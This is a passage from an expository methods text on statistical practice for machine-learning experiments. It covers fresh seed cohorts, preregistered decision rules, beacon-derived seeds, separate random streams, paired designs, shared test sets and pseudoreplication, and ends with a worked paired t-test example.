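The second and third rows overlap in the angle network, where each seed generates its own headings and turns. They are separate for a language model trained on one fixed collection of text, because a new seed only rearranges that text. They are also separate in MedForge-RSI, where the learning images were redrawn but the detector's weights never changed.

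A study can handle its test data strictly and still provide little evidence about new networks. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on networks that learn to represent fluids, fixed its rules before anyone opened the test data. But in two of its studies, the intervals come from resampling test trajectories for three training seeds, and the paper states that they "do not include seed variance". The intervals show only how precisely the researchers measured those networks. Shan's confirmation also used separate data, and a second software package then reproduced all twelve effect estimates for the surviving candidate. Every test involved the same trained model, however, so Shan limits the conclusion to that model.

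Some tests refresh several things at once. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares simulations that use the measured wiring of the mushroom body, an insect brain region, with simulations that use scrambled wiring. After an exploratory result, the researchers wrote down four predictions and reran the study with 200 new parameter settings, new simulation seeds and newly scrambled networks, but the same metric. All four predictions held, though one did so narrowly. The researchers had predicted a crossover point between 0.13 and 0.23, and the rerun gave 0.218 and 0.228 for two kinds of scrambling. The rerun used the same measured wiring, so it can't show whether another animal's wiring would give the same result.

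A pattern that held for every seed in one setting can fail in a new one. On Huang and colleagues' main image collection, none of the 40 runs of their standard method assigned task-specific parameters to the last block. On a collection of bird photographs, all three AugReg runs did. Huang and colleagues had also registered a prediction about how two kinds of gain would rank across three image collections, and it held in only three of six comparisons.

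It makes sense to change the seeds before the environment, because if a claim fails when both are new, the researcher can't tell whether the mechanism was peculiar to the first few networks or to the first task. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for automated brain-imaging research, has separate roles for these steps. It freezes each candidate finding together with the number of tests behind it, then tests the finding on held-out internal data and on outside cohorts.

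### Why not pool the cohorts?

Adding the three discovery runs to the ten fresh ones would give the test a smaller standard error and so more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. Leaving them out may therefore seem wasteful.

In the example of the eight subspaces, pooling the three discovery runs with the ten fresh ones lowers the standard error from 0.0126 to 0.0111 but brings back the selection bias. If there is no effect, the winner's expected gain is 0.033 in the discovery runs and zero in the fresh ones, so the pooled mean is expected to be about 0.008. A one-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 15%. Some of the apparent extra power comes from this bias toward positive results. Training three more fresh networks would reduce the standard error by the same amount without the bias.

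Pooling runs can also hide disagreement between them. The three-run mean of 79.3% for MedForge-RSI suggests that the configuration makes no difference. The individual scores show one high run that led to the claim and two lower runs that did not support it.

The early runs may not measure the same thing as the later ones. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, began with an exploratory experiment on ten seeds. After an independent review found flaws in the design, Shulman changed it and analyzed twenty new seeds without the old numbers. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study in post-quantum security, gives no single total for its confirmatory data because some of its files mix screening and confirmatory results, and a combined total would count the screening results as confirmatory.

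Combining the runs is sometimes legitimate. If the researcher had settled every detail of the claim before seeing the first three networks, those networks would count as test data too. If the researcher had really considered only those eight candidates, a statistician could model the selection and use all thirteen runs. Neither condition is likely to hold when the claim came from looking at plots.

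The discovery runs still belong in the paper because they show how the claim arose and let readers see how much the estimated effect shrank on new runs. *frb100-40 After Two Decades* (2026), a study of search algorithms, lists its discovery and validation cohorts separately and treats the discovery cohort as exploratory throughout. If the claim fails on the fresh cohort and a researcher revises it after studying those ten networks to find out why, they become a discovery cohort too, and the revised claim needs another set of seeds.

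## How are the seeds fixed, and what does fixing them prevent?

A fresh cohort removes the selection effect only if the researcher can't choose among the fresh runs. Someone who trains fourteen new angle networks and reports the best ten, or who redefines a ring after seeing the first few, turns the new runs into another discovery cohort. To prevent this, researchers define the test and list the seeds before training starts, then report every run.

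### Freezing the test

The researcher first freezes the training code, settings and analysis code, for example by publishing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. The researcher also names the endpoint (the score that will decide the claim) and the decision rule (the result that will count as success). For the angle network, the endpoint might be the rise in error after removing the ring's plane, minus the rise after removing a random plane. The rule might require a mean of at least 5 degrees over ten new networks, with the whole 95% interval above zero.

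Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, registered a test like this for a model that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws. Their claim is about accuracy rather than mechanism, but the procedure is the same. They posted the scripts, 18 seeds and the decision rule on the Open Science Framework (OSF), which stores and timestamps research plans. The rule required their pretraining method to beat a standard classifier by at least 0.8 percentage points on average, with two kinds of 95% interval above zero. The method passed, with a gain of 0.92 points and lower limits of 0.51 and 0.45, but it missed a stronger label that they had registered for gains of at least 1 point. If they had set the threshold afterwards, readers could not tell whether they had picked 0.8 to fit the result.

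Any bugs in the scoring program are frozen along with its code, so it helps to check the program first. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn midway through training to follow a girl's name with "she", and sometimes lose the rule again. For one set of experiments, they wrote a second scoring program from the registered text, without relying on the first program's code. The two programs had to agree on made-up results before anyone read the real ones.

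The researcher then lists the seeds and checks them against every seed used earlier, including those from debugging and abandoned versions, because somebody may already know how those runs turned out. Low numbers and favourites such as 42 are especially likely to have been used already. Liu and Tan excluded all the seeds from two earlier rounds of their project.

### Poor runs, early stops and crashes

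Replacing even one disappointing run can bias a small cohort. Suppose two arms have the same true mean, and their paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. If the researcher finds a fault in the worst of ten runs and trains a replacement, the expected mean difference rises from zero to about 0.006, or half a standard error. Replacing the worst two raises it to about 0.010. The fault may be real, but the good runs probably also have faults that nobody looks for.

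Choosing when to stop causes a similar problem. A researcher might test for a difference after ten runs and, if the test finds none, add ten more and test again, up to a total of fifty. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14%. Liu and Tan therefore fixed the number of seeds and barred themselves from adding any.

An earlier test had already given them reason to want more seeds. A day before registering the 18-seed test, they had registered a nine-seed test of a simpler version of the method. That version gained 1.09 points on average, but the test failed because one interval reached 0.1 points below zero. Instead of adding runs to the first nine, they registered a new test with 18 unused seeds and a revised method, and reported the earlier failure. They later ran the simpler version on the same 18 seeds as an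 extra analysis, and it gained 1.14 points, so the first test probably failed because it had too few runs.

Crashes need a separate rule. Liu and Tan used a program that would classify any failure from its error messages, without access to the scores. It would retry the same seed up to twice after a machine fault, such as running out of memory, and switch to the next of twelve backup seeds after a training failure. No run failed, so the program never did either.

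Retrying after a machine fault is reasonable, but replacing failed training runs is riskier. If a method makes training collapse on one seed in five, replacing the collapsed runs hides part of what the method does. For a claim about what training usually produces, it is safer to count a collapsed run as one without the mechanism, or to report the result both ways.

A measurement can also fail in a run that trained normally. Li and Sreedhar tracked how strongly each model preferred "she" to "he" after a girl's name, and predicted that this preference would reverse just as the rule disappeared from the model's answers. They registered a minimum strength the preference had to reach before they would use a run to test this timing. One of three runs on web text fell short, so they tested the timing on only the other two. Across the paper, they counted 22 predictions as passed, 12 as failed and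 8 as impossible to score. Keeping the last group separate stops a failed measurement from counting for or against a claim.

Sometimes a safeguard has to change after the test has begun. In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, the researchers tested whether published models of video games respond to a player's actions. Two of their integrity checks stopped the run, one because of a bug in its log and the other because it allowed too little rounding error. They admit they should have noticed the second problem earlier, since the pilot had already come close to the limit. They posted a note on OSF about each change before resuming, kept the stopped runs and restarted from the same seeds. When the second check stopped the run, they had computed no scores for the games in which the actions had real effects, so those scores couldn't have influenced the new limit.

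A rule can also be too strict. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, Panossian (2026) registered a rule that each step would run only once. In one stage, three runs timed out during a check of timestamp files, before reading any data for their samples. Panossian repeated them, and the software marked the whole stage invalid even though all 320 samples were complete and every check of the data passed. A rule allowing retries after machine faults would have avoided this confusing label, but the hypothesis would still have failed by a wide margin.

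### Could someone have tried the seeds already?

A registered list shows that the researcher named the seeds before the official runs, but it doesn't rule out earlier private runs with the same seeds. Someone who can train 200 angle networks over a weekend could look for ten good ones and register their seeds.

Using consecutive seeds makes it harder to pick the ones that gave favorable results. Two hundred seeds contain only 191 consecutive blocks of ten, compared with more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible sets of ten. A list such as 201 to 210 is therefore more convincing than ten scattered numbers with no explanation.

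Liu and Tan chose their scattered seeds by a published rule. They used the first eight characters of the hash of their earlier registration to start a random number generator, then drew the seeds from a pool of unused numbers. Anyone can rerun the script and get the same list. But Liu and Tan already knew the hash when they wrote the script, so a dishonest researcher in their position could have tried several scripts and trained models with the seeds from each. That would take a lot of computing, since their main test alone took almost 12 hours on one graphics card.

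Public randomness closes this gap, because the seeds don't exist until after registration. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes the ideal beacon as one whose output nobody can predict or manipulate. The video game tests used the drand beacon, and their protocol specified in advance which of its future numbers to use. OSF recorded the registration at 06:27:24 UTC on 6 November 2026, the number was due at 06:29:00, and the run began at 06:32:52. Every seed was derived from a master value, produced by combining this number with the protocol's hash. Others had already trained the models, so these seeds controlled game episodes and test draws, but the same method would work for training seeds.

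The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites an audit proposal from the US standards agency's beacon project, in which one publishes a statement, waits for a later beacon number, and hashes the two together to get the seed. Changing the statement afterwards would change the seed.

Readers still have to trust the beacon. If one machine produces the numbers, its owner or an intruder could predict or influence them, as *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out. Several organizations run drand jointly, which reduces this risk. The video game researchers didn't verify the beacon's digital signature, but they saved it, so anyone can verify the signature later.

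Li and Sreedhar instead trained 18 models from seeds 1042 to 1044, using the same settings as the exploratory runs, and left them unevaluated. They registered two predictions, which a frozen program would score exactly once. As of the paper's June 2026 version, nobody had scored the predictions, so they don't yet support or contradict the findings. Training the models early keeps later results from influencing the training settings. But the researchers have the finished models and could evaluate them privately without leaving a public trace.

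| How researchers fix the seeds | What a reader can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list in a registration | The list predates the reported runs | Someone tried the seeds privately |
| Seeds derived from an earlier hash | The published script gives those seeds | Someone tried several scripts |
| Seeds from a later beacon number | Nobody could know the seeds at registration | Someone controlled the beacon, or registered several protocols and reported one |
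| Quarantined runs, scored once | The predictions predate the published scores | Someone looked at the runs early |

For small networks, a beacon is probably worth using because private trials take little compute and the extra code is short. For a model that takes weeks to train, a consecutive list of seeds is already fairly convincing. With any of these methods, a researcher can still leave a failed cohort unpublished, although a public registration makes the omission easier to notice.

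### A separate stream for each purpose

Even a well-chosen list of seeds can fail if the code turns it into overlapping random numbers, as Mo's first seed formulas did. Suppose the angle network's code calculates each seed as 1000 + 10 × role + run, with role 0 for the initial weights and role 1 for the training data. With runs 1 to 10, every seed is different, but an eleventh run would use seed 1011 for its weights, which run 1 already uses for its training data.

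Using the same random numbers for one run's initial weights and another run's data may have little visible effect, although the runs are no longer strictly independent. If the training and test sequences are generated from the same random numbers, however, the network may be tested on sequences it has already seen.

Additive formulas can also make a new cohort reuse random numbers from an old one. *ev-flow* (2026), a generator of synthetic charging data for electric vehicles, computes each seed by adding a master seed, an offset for the purpose and the vehicle's number. The software will not load if two purposes have the same offset, which prevents one kind of collision. But vehicle 2 with one master seed still gets the same random stream as vehicle 1 with the next master seed. Replications that use consecutive master seeds would therefore reuse almost all the random numbers.

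One way to prevent collisions is to derive all the streams from a single parent seed. NumPy's SeedSequence does this by creating separate child seeds.

Another solution is to give each random-number stream a full name and use the name's hash as the seed. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* does this in a later test, building each name from the study, phase, arm, task, condition, data split, test unit and purpose. Even similar names then give unrelated seeds. In a paired training experiment, the name of a stream that both arms share must leave out the arm, or the two networks will start from different weights.

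Hashing can still produce duplicate seeds. These researchers kept only the first four bytes of each hash, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds. Among 5,392 seeds, the chance that at least two match is about 0.3%, but among 100,000 it is 69%. It is therefore worth checking the full list for duplicates before training, or keeping more of the hash.

### When the same seed gives different numbers

As mentioned earlier, the two arms of the angle experiment can fall out of step if the noise and the training data come from the same generator. In the table below, the noise arm takes an extra number from the sequence after each heading:

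| Number in the sequence | Arm without noise | Arm with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Heading 1 | Heading 1 |
| 0.15 | Heading 2 | Disturbance 1 |
| 0.88 | Heading 3 | Heading 2 |
| 0.31 | Heading 4 | Disturbance 2 |

Two simulations that start from the same seed can stop using matching random numbers if one makes an extra draw. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics. "Common random numbers" means giving two scenarios the same random inputs so that their difference is less noisy. In the paper's example, a vaccine that does nothing still requires one random draw per recipient to decide whether it works. Those extra draws change the numbers used for every later infection and recovery, so the simulated epidemic can change even though the vaccine has no effect.

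Losing the match doesn't bias the average difference across many independent seeds, but it does make the estimate less precise. With *M* pairs, the variance of the mean difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / *M*,

where A and B are the two arms' scores. Shared random inputs help by making the covariance positive. For example, if each arm's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.7 within seeds, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.039. With no correlation, it is 0.071. A single pair also becomes harder to interpret, because its two networks differ in their random inputs as well as in the arm.

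Separate streams fix the problem shown in the table above, because the disturbances no longer use up numbers meant for headings. Separate streams are usually enough when both arms process the same batches in the same order. They help less when an arm changes which events happen, as in a game or a traffic simulation, because an extra event can shift every later draw of the same kind.

Buffalo and colleagues address this by tying each random number to an event instead of a position in a sequence. The code calculates the number from the seed and a label for the event, using a generator designed for direct lookup. In the angle network, the label for a disturbance might be "run 7, batch 300, sequence 12, step 40". Both arms then get the same number for the same event, whatever else has happened. No numbering scheme can pair an event that occurs in only one arm.

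Their do-nothing vaccine also suggests a test for training code. The researcher sets the size of the disturbances to zero but still runs the code that draws them. On the same machine with repeatable arithmetic, the two arms should then produce identical networks. If they don't, something besides the noise differs between them. A match is reassuring but not conclusive, since real noise might change the order of events where zero noise does not.

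Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found that their own benchmark failed to pair its runs correctly. The benchmark simulates traffic in Rabat and Tangier and compares programs that assign electric cars to charging stations. It used the same random number generator for station failures and for the programs' own random choices. One learning program could draw up to 64 numbers per learning step, while a baseline that chose stations at random drew one, so programs started from the same seed could face different station failures.

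Moumni and colleagues checked 42 pairs of runs that compared two reward settings for a learning program. The number of vehicles had its own seed and matched in all 42 pairs, but no pair had the same number of station failures in every episode. Total failures over fifteen episodes differed in 34 pairs, by as many as 16.

They then ran 56 new simulations, half with the old shared generator and half with separate ones, to see whether the fault had changed their conclusion about the reward settings. They found no detectable change in eight comparisons. This is weak reassurance, because the tests could not have detected even a large change. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value was 0.016, but their correction for eight tests required 0.006. Still, the smallest observed p-value was 0.22, so there was little sign of a change even without the correction.

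### Does a rerun have to match exactly?

Fixing seeds commits researchers to performing and reporting particular runs. A computation is bitwise deterministic if rerunning it gives the same result down to the last digit. A study can have either without the other. When the video game researchers restarted their test, all 84 units they compared came out identical, which confirmed that the repairs had not changed the data.

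Most population claims don't need this precision. Even if rounding differences like those in Tang and colleagues' reruns would give a second run of seed 7 different weights, the first completed run is still one draw from what training can produce, and the researcher still has to report it. The spread between runs already includes the effect of this hardware noise.

Exact repeatability matters more when a run crashes. If a restart can give a different network, a researcher who has seen the early results could restart the run to try for a better one. Researchers should therefore decide, before anyone sees a score, whether a crashed run resumes from its last saved checkpoint or starts again. Hardware can also bias the comparison if one arm runs on newer processors than the other. Ideally, both members of a pair should run on the same type of machine, or each arm should at least use the same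 mix of machines.

Tiny numerical differences can also affect scoring. In an earlier simulation in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, identical action sequences could get scores that differed in their last digits because the computer processed them at different positions in a batch. These differences would have broken exact ties in a ranking, so the researchers gave identical sequences the same score before ranking them.

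Running a model through an online service adds another source of noise. The provider may process a request alongside different requests each time, which can change the rounding and occasionally the chosen word, even with random sampling turned off. A seed sent with the request may not prevent this. If these differences could be as large as the effect under study, the researcher should repeat each test several times, alternating between the arms, and average the repeats within each training run. The repeats measure the service's noise, so they don't count as additional training seeds.

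## Why are all models tested on the same trajectories?

A network's score depends partly on the test sequences. If a set contains many fast turns, every angle network will do worse on it, whether or not it was trained with noise. Researchers therefore give all the networks the same sequences, so that neither group gets an easier test. The result then depends on those particular sequences, and researchers may be tempted to treat each of the thousands as an independent result.

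### What a score contains

It helps to think of each network's score as an overall average plus five parts. The standard deviations below are invented.

| Part | Meaning for the angle network | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm effect | What training with noise does to the average network | The quantity of interest |
| Seed effect | How far this run is from its arm's average | 0.04 |
| Test-set effect | How easy or hard these sequences are for every network | 0.03 |
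| Arm-by-test-set interaction | How far these sequences favour one arm over the other | 0 for now |
| Residual | Everything else, such as random disturbances during the test | 0.01 |

When both networks in a pair take the same test, the test-set effect is in both scores and disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The seed effects and residuals remain. With independent parts, the paired difference varies as follows:

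| Design | Variance of a paired difference | Standard deviation | Standard error over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate test set for each model | 2 × (0.04² + 0.03² + 0.01²) = 0.0052 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| One shared test set | 2 × (0.04² + 0.01²) = 0.0034 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| One shared test set, seed effects correlated at 0.5 between arms | 2 × (0.5 × 0.04² + 0.01²) = 0.0018 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

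If the models were tested on separate trajectories and their seed effects were unrelated, the researcher would need about 29 pairs to match the precision of ten pairs in the last row.

The choice of test items can affect scores more than the differences between runs do. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analyzed 25 language models that differed in their pretraining seed. On a shared set of 872 sentences from film reviews, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.005. Drawing 872 new sentences would move a single model's accuracy by about 0.009. All 25 models got the same 82% of the sentences right, so a sample with fewer hard sentences would probably have raised every score. On another task, with only 277 test items, the standard deviation was 0.061 between runs and about 0.029 from sampling the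 items, so a shared test set would help less there.

Sharing a seed between arms is less dependable. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on the film reviews and found a correlation of 0.48 between runs with the same pretraining seed. But in two comparisons of small image classifiers, with ten matched pairs each, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.44. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. If the true correlation were −0.44, the standard deviation in the invented example would be 0.069, nearly as high as with separate test sets.

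### These trajectories, or trajectories like them?

Suppose that training with noise helps mainly on fast turns, and that the shared test set contains more fast turns than usual. Subtraction doesn't remove this arm-by-test-set interaction, so all ten paired differences will make the noise arm look slightly better than it is.

Knopov and Shvai therefore separate two questions. The first is how much the arms differ on this particular test set, averaged over all the runs that training could produce. The second is how much they differ over the whole population from which the test set came. The answers are the same if there is no interaction. Otherwise, more runs make the first answer more precise without narrowing the gap between the two. The spread between runs does not reveal this gap, because the interaction shifts every pair equally.

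To see how much this matters, take the last row of the table above and add an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each arm:

| Pairs of runs | Standard error calculated from the spread | True standard error for the population, one shared test set | True standard error for the population, new test set for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
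| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

If all pairs shared one test set, the standard error estimated from a thousand pairs would be about a tenth of the true one. In the last column, each pair of networks gets a new test set, which both networks share. The test-set effect still cancels within each pair, but the interaction now varies between pairs, so it averages out and adds to the observed spread.

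Even so, a single shared set lets the researcher compare runs directly and see which sequences every network fails on. For the angle task, the simplest solution is to make the shared set very large, because simulated sequences take almost no effort to generate and quadrupling their number halves the interaction. When sequences are scarce, the researcher can save every network's score on every sequence and then resample the sequences, using the same resample for all networks. The more the mean difference varies between resamples, the more it depends on the particular sequences.

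Neither method helps if the whole collection is unrepresentative. Someone who generates only slow turns learns nothing about fast ones, however many they test. Knopov and Shvai treat the choice of benchmark as a further source of uncertainty, which researchers can study only by using several benchmarks or by modelling how benchmarks arise. One of their examples compares two ways of training image models to recognize unfamiliar kinds of pictures. One scored 0.028 higher than the other on photographs of house numbers but 0.012 lower on a collection of scenes. The reversal may be due to chance, since each method had only two runs, but averaging over the collections would have hidden it.

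### A memory advantage on 64 maps

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the effects of seeds, maps and evaluation noise separately. In its task, a player on a 7 × 7 grid has 32 steps to pick up a red ball and sees only the 5 × 5 area in front of it. The two networks were an LSTM, which is recurrent and can carry information from step to step, and an MLP, which responds only to its current view. Both were trained from the same 30 seeds and scored on the same 64 maps.

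The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other.

Both networks choose their moves partly at random, so the same network can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. To measure this noise, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every finished network three more times on each map. For the MLP, the variance of a single episode's result broke down like this:

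| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% |
| Seed-by-map interaction (some runs do better on particular maps) | 0.0184 | 8% |
| Random moves | 0.1313 | 54% |

The seed accounts for little of the variance between single episodes but more of the variance between runs, because a run's score is an average over 64 episodes. Averaging reduces the variance from random moves to about 0.0021 and the seed-by-map variance to 0.0003, while the seed variance stays at 0.0032. Random moves therefore account for only 37% of the variance between MLP runs in a single evaluation. They matter much more for a yes-or-no score. The study counted a run as having "acquired" the task if it passed a threshold at two checkpoints in a row, and replaying the same checkpoints changed that result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

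Every run plays the same maps, so the map variance adds nothing to the differences between runs. But it leaves an error with a standard deviation of √(0.0911/64), or 3.8 points, in estimates for new maps. Even with unlimited seeds, a 95% interval for the MLP's success rate on new maps would extend at least 7.4 points on each side.

The gap between the networks is less affected, because difficulty shared by both cancels out. Some maps still favour the LSTM more than others, which is the arm-by-map interaction. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that measuring the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for these 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. Those figures imply that doubling the test to 128 maps would cut the 178 seeds to about 33. For claims about new maps, adding maps therefore helps far more than adding seeds.

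None of this explains why the LSTM wins. The obvious explanation is that it remembers what it has seen, but a network with a memory can also count steps. That helps in this game because episodes end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time. Reveron-Fonseca tested this on 64 new maps, with 20 new seeds for the main arms and 10 for those marked with an asterisk:

| Network | Success on the new maps |
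|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% |
| LSTM with its memory erased before every step | 67.0% |
| The same, but told the step number* | 91.5% |
| MLP of about the LSTM's size* | 65.1% |
| The same, but told the step number | 91.7% |

Erasing the LSTM's memory lowered its performance by 28 points, and the intact LSTM beat the erased version on all 20 seeds. But giving the erased network the step number restored 24 points on the ten seeds they shared. The written plan required the LSTM to beat the large MLP with a clock by at least 15 points, and it won by only 3.3. On this task, the LSTM seems to use its memory mainly as a clock. The arms marked with asterisks were added after some results were known, so Reveron-Fonseca treats them as exploratory, although their effects are large.

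### A new set of puzzles for each seed

In some studies, each seed has its own test set, shared by the models being compared. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize the objects in pictures of grid puzzles, then planned moves using each puzzle's known rules. They compared this approach with a purely neural model that also had to learn the rules.

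They used ten seeds. For each training environment, they generated 3,200 training trajectories and 800 test trajectories. The seed shuffled the training trajectories, and each training set took the first 50, 200, 800 or 3,200 in that order. Each larger set therefore contained the smaller ones, so different amounts of data could also be compared within a seed. The seed also set the initial weights, the batch order and any training noise. For the planning test, each seed drew 100 of the 800 test puzzles, and every method had to solve the same 100.

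All models are tested on the same trajectories, so the difficulty of the puzzles cancels when models are compared within each seed. Most of any interaction between model and puzzle varies from seed to seed and so appears in the spread across seeds. The spread does not capture any part of the interaction that is specific to the whole pool of 800.

Andreoni and colleagues report each method's mean and standard deviation over the seeds, rather than the paired differences. This hardly matters for their main comparison, on a puzzle whose door keeps opening and closing, where their method solved 94.9% and the neural model 7.2%. It matters more for their comparison of two versions of their own planner. On a puzzle with extra lava, the version that adds random noise during planning solved 88.4% (standard deviation 2.8) and the version without it 86.2% (3.5). If the two sets of scores were unrelated,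 the difference of 2.2 points would be about 1.6 standard errors. If they correlated at 0.8, which is plausible because both versions used the same trained networks and the same puzzles, it would be 3.3 standard errors. Readers would need the ten paired differences to work out the correct figure.

The standard deviations are also hard to attribute to differences between training runs. If a single planner solves 88.4% of the 800 puzzles, its score on random draws of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. This is slightly more than the reported 2.8, so the spread may come almost entirely from which puzzles were drawn.

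### Ten models are not 10,000 tests

Suppose the researcher scores ten pairs of angle networks on the same 1,000 trajectories and subtracts within each trajectory. This gives 10,000 differences, but they are not independent, so the researcher should not calculate the standard error as if they were.

In the invented example, a residual of 0.01 in an average over 1,000 trajectories corresponds to about 0.32 on a single trajectory. With no seed correlation between arms, the difference on one trajectory has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Dividing this by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.0045, a quarter of the correct value of 0.058/√10, or 0.018, from the ten paired differences. If the arms didn't differ, a test using the smaller standard error would give a significant result about 63% of the time instead of 5%.

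All 1,000 differences from one pair contain the same seed effects, so any two of them have a correlation of about 0.016. A correlation ρ among *m* results from each pair multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which here is about 17. The 10,000 differences therefore estimate the mean only about as precisely as 600 independent ones would. Testing each network on a million trajectories would lower the true standard error only from 0.0184 to 0.0179, because the seed effects would remain.

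Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent". In its example, a million data packets from one run of a simulated computer network are one experimental unit, observed a million times. The guide advises students to reduce each run to a single number before calculating any statistics.

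Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, show how large the difference can be. They trained networks to play Craftax, a survival game, and scored each one on the same 1,024 worlds, ten times per world. After they averaged the ten attempts on each world, the standard error of one network's average return was about 0.19, while the standard deviation between three training runs was 0.57. Individual skills varied far more between runs. In another three runs of the same method, the player defeated a gnome warrior in 0%, 1.8% and 24.6% of episodes. Each rate is precise because it comes from 10,240 episodes, but the rates vary too much to predict the result of a fourth run.

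More runs don't help if the analysis ignores the differences between them. In a simulation by Knopov and Shvai, nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time when seed effects were large. Adding runs made the intervals narrower but no more reliable.

Repeating a test item also adds less information than it seems to. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, ran two AI agents three times on each of 80 test worlds. Each agent's results on the same world were correlated (0.66 for one agent and 0.69 for the other), so each agent's 240 attempts gave only about as much information as 100 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, never counts generated answers as independent. In one of its measurements, counting them that way would have inflated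 the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

What counts as an independent unit depends on the claim. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), which studies attacks hidden in the text that AI agents read, warns against treating four models on three tasks as twelve results. Its claims across tasks have a sample size of only three or four, the number of tasks, because models working on the same task face much the same situation. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026), a robotics study, counts independent starting situations and does not treat extra training seeds as a larger sample. That is appropriate because its intervals describe particular trained models, not what training usually produces.

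### When the shared test set must be new

Scoring twenty networks on one test set in a single pass does no harm. But if the results influence a later choice, such as which subspace to remove or which checkpoint to report, the test set becomes part of the discovery data, and new training seeds don't fix this.

Suppose the researcher tries eight equally good versions of the noise arm, each with enough runs that the seed effects average out. If each version's interaction with the test set has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the eight will score about 0.014 above their true average. The researcher then trains the winner from ten new seeds. Its expected advantage is still 0.014 on the old trajectories, because its interaction with them hasn't changed, but zero on new ones. An error of 0.014 is about as large as the standard error of a ten-run mean in this example, so it could easily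 make a null result look like a success.

Knopov and Shvai state that their method requires the runs to be independent of the test set, and note that their own data may not meet this condition. Researchers often use the test sets for those language tasks to choose which checkpoint to keep, and it is unclear from the models' documentation whether that happened here.

For a simulated task, a new test set requires only a new random stream, so there is little reason to reuse an old set. Recorded data are harder to replace, so researchers should set some aside before they look for a mechanism. If they have already used all the data, they can still test the claim on new seeds, but the result applies only to those recordings and may be somewhat too favourable.

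Reveron-Fonseca used one set of maps for training, a second for choosing checkpoints and a third for the first round of scores, and removed duplicate layouts. The 64 new maps in the clock experiment were a fourth set, built without running any network on them. The software opened this set only after the analysis was final, and would not open it again for a different analysis. The LSTM beat the large MLP with a clock by 4.9 points on the earlier test maps, whose results were already known, and by 3.3 points on the sealed maps. Reuse of the earlier maps may explain part of the drop, but the two tests also used different checkpoints. The other results on the sealed maps were already known when the erased network with a clock was tested on them, so a strict test of that network would need another new set.

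## What can ten paired differences show?

Suppose the researcher has trained ten fresh angle networks from seeds listed in advance. In each network, the researcher removes the plane that holds the ring and measures the error in the final heading. The researcher then restores the network, removes a random plane instead and measures the error again on the same trajectories. Errors are fractions of a half-turn, so 0.05 is 9 degrees. Subtracting the second error from the first gives one paired difference per run:

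| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The mean is 0.061, or 11 degrees. The squared distances of the ten values from this mean add up to 0.01249. Dividing by 9 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.037, and dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.012.

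A 95% interval for the mean extends 2.26 standard errors each way. This multiplier, from the t distribution, is larger than the 1.96 used for big samples because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from 0.034 to 0.088, or about 6 to 16 degrees. These results would pass the decision rule suggested earlier, which required a mean of at least 5 degrees and an interval entirely above zero.

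In a paired t-test on the same numbers, the mean difference is 5.18 standard errors from zero. If the true mean were zero, the probability of a result at least this far from zero in either direction would be about 0.0006.

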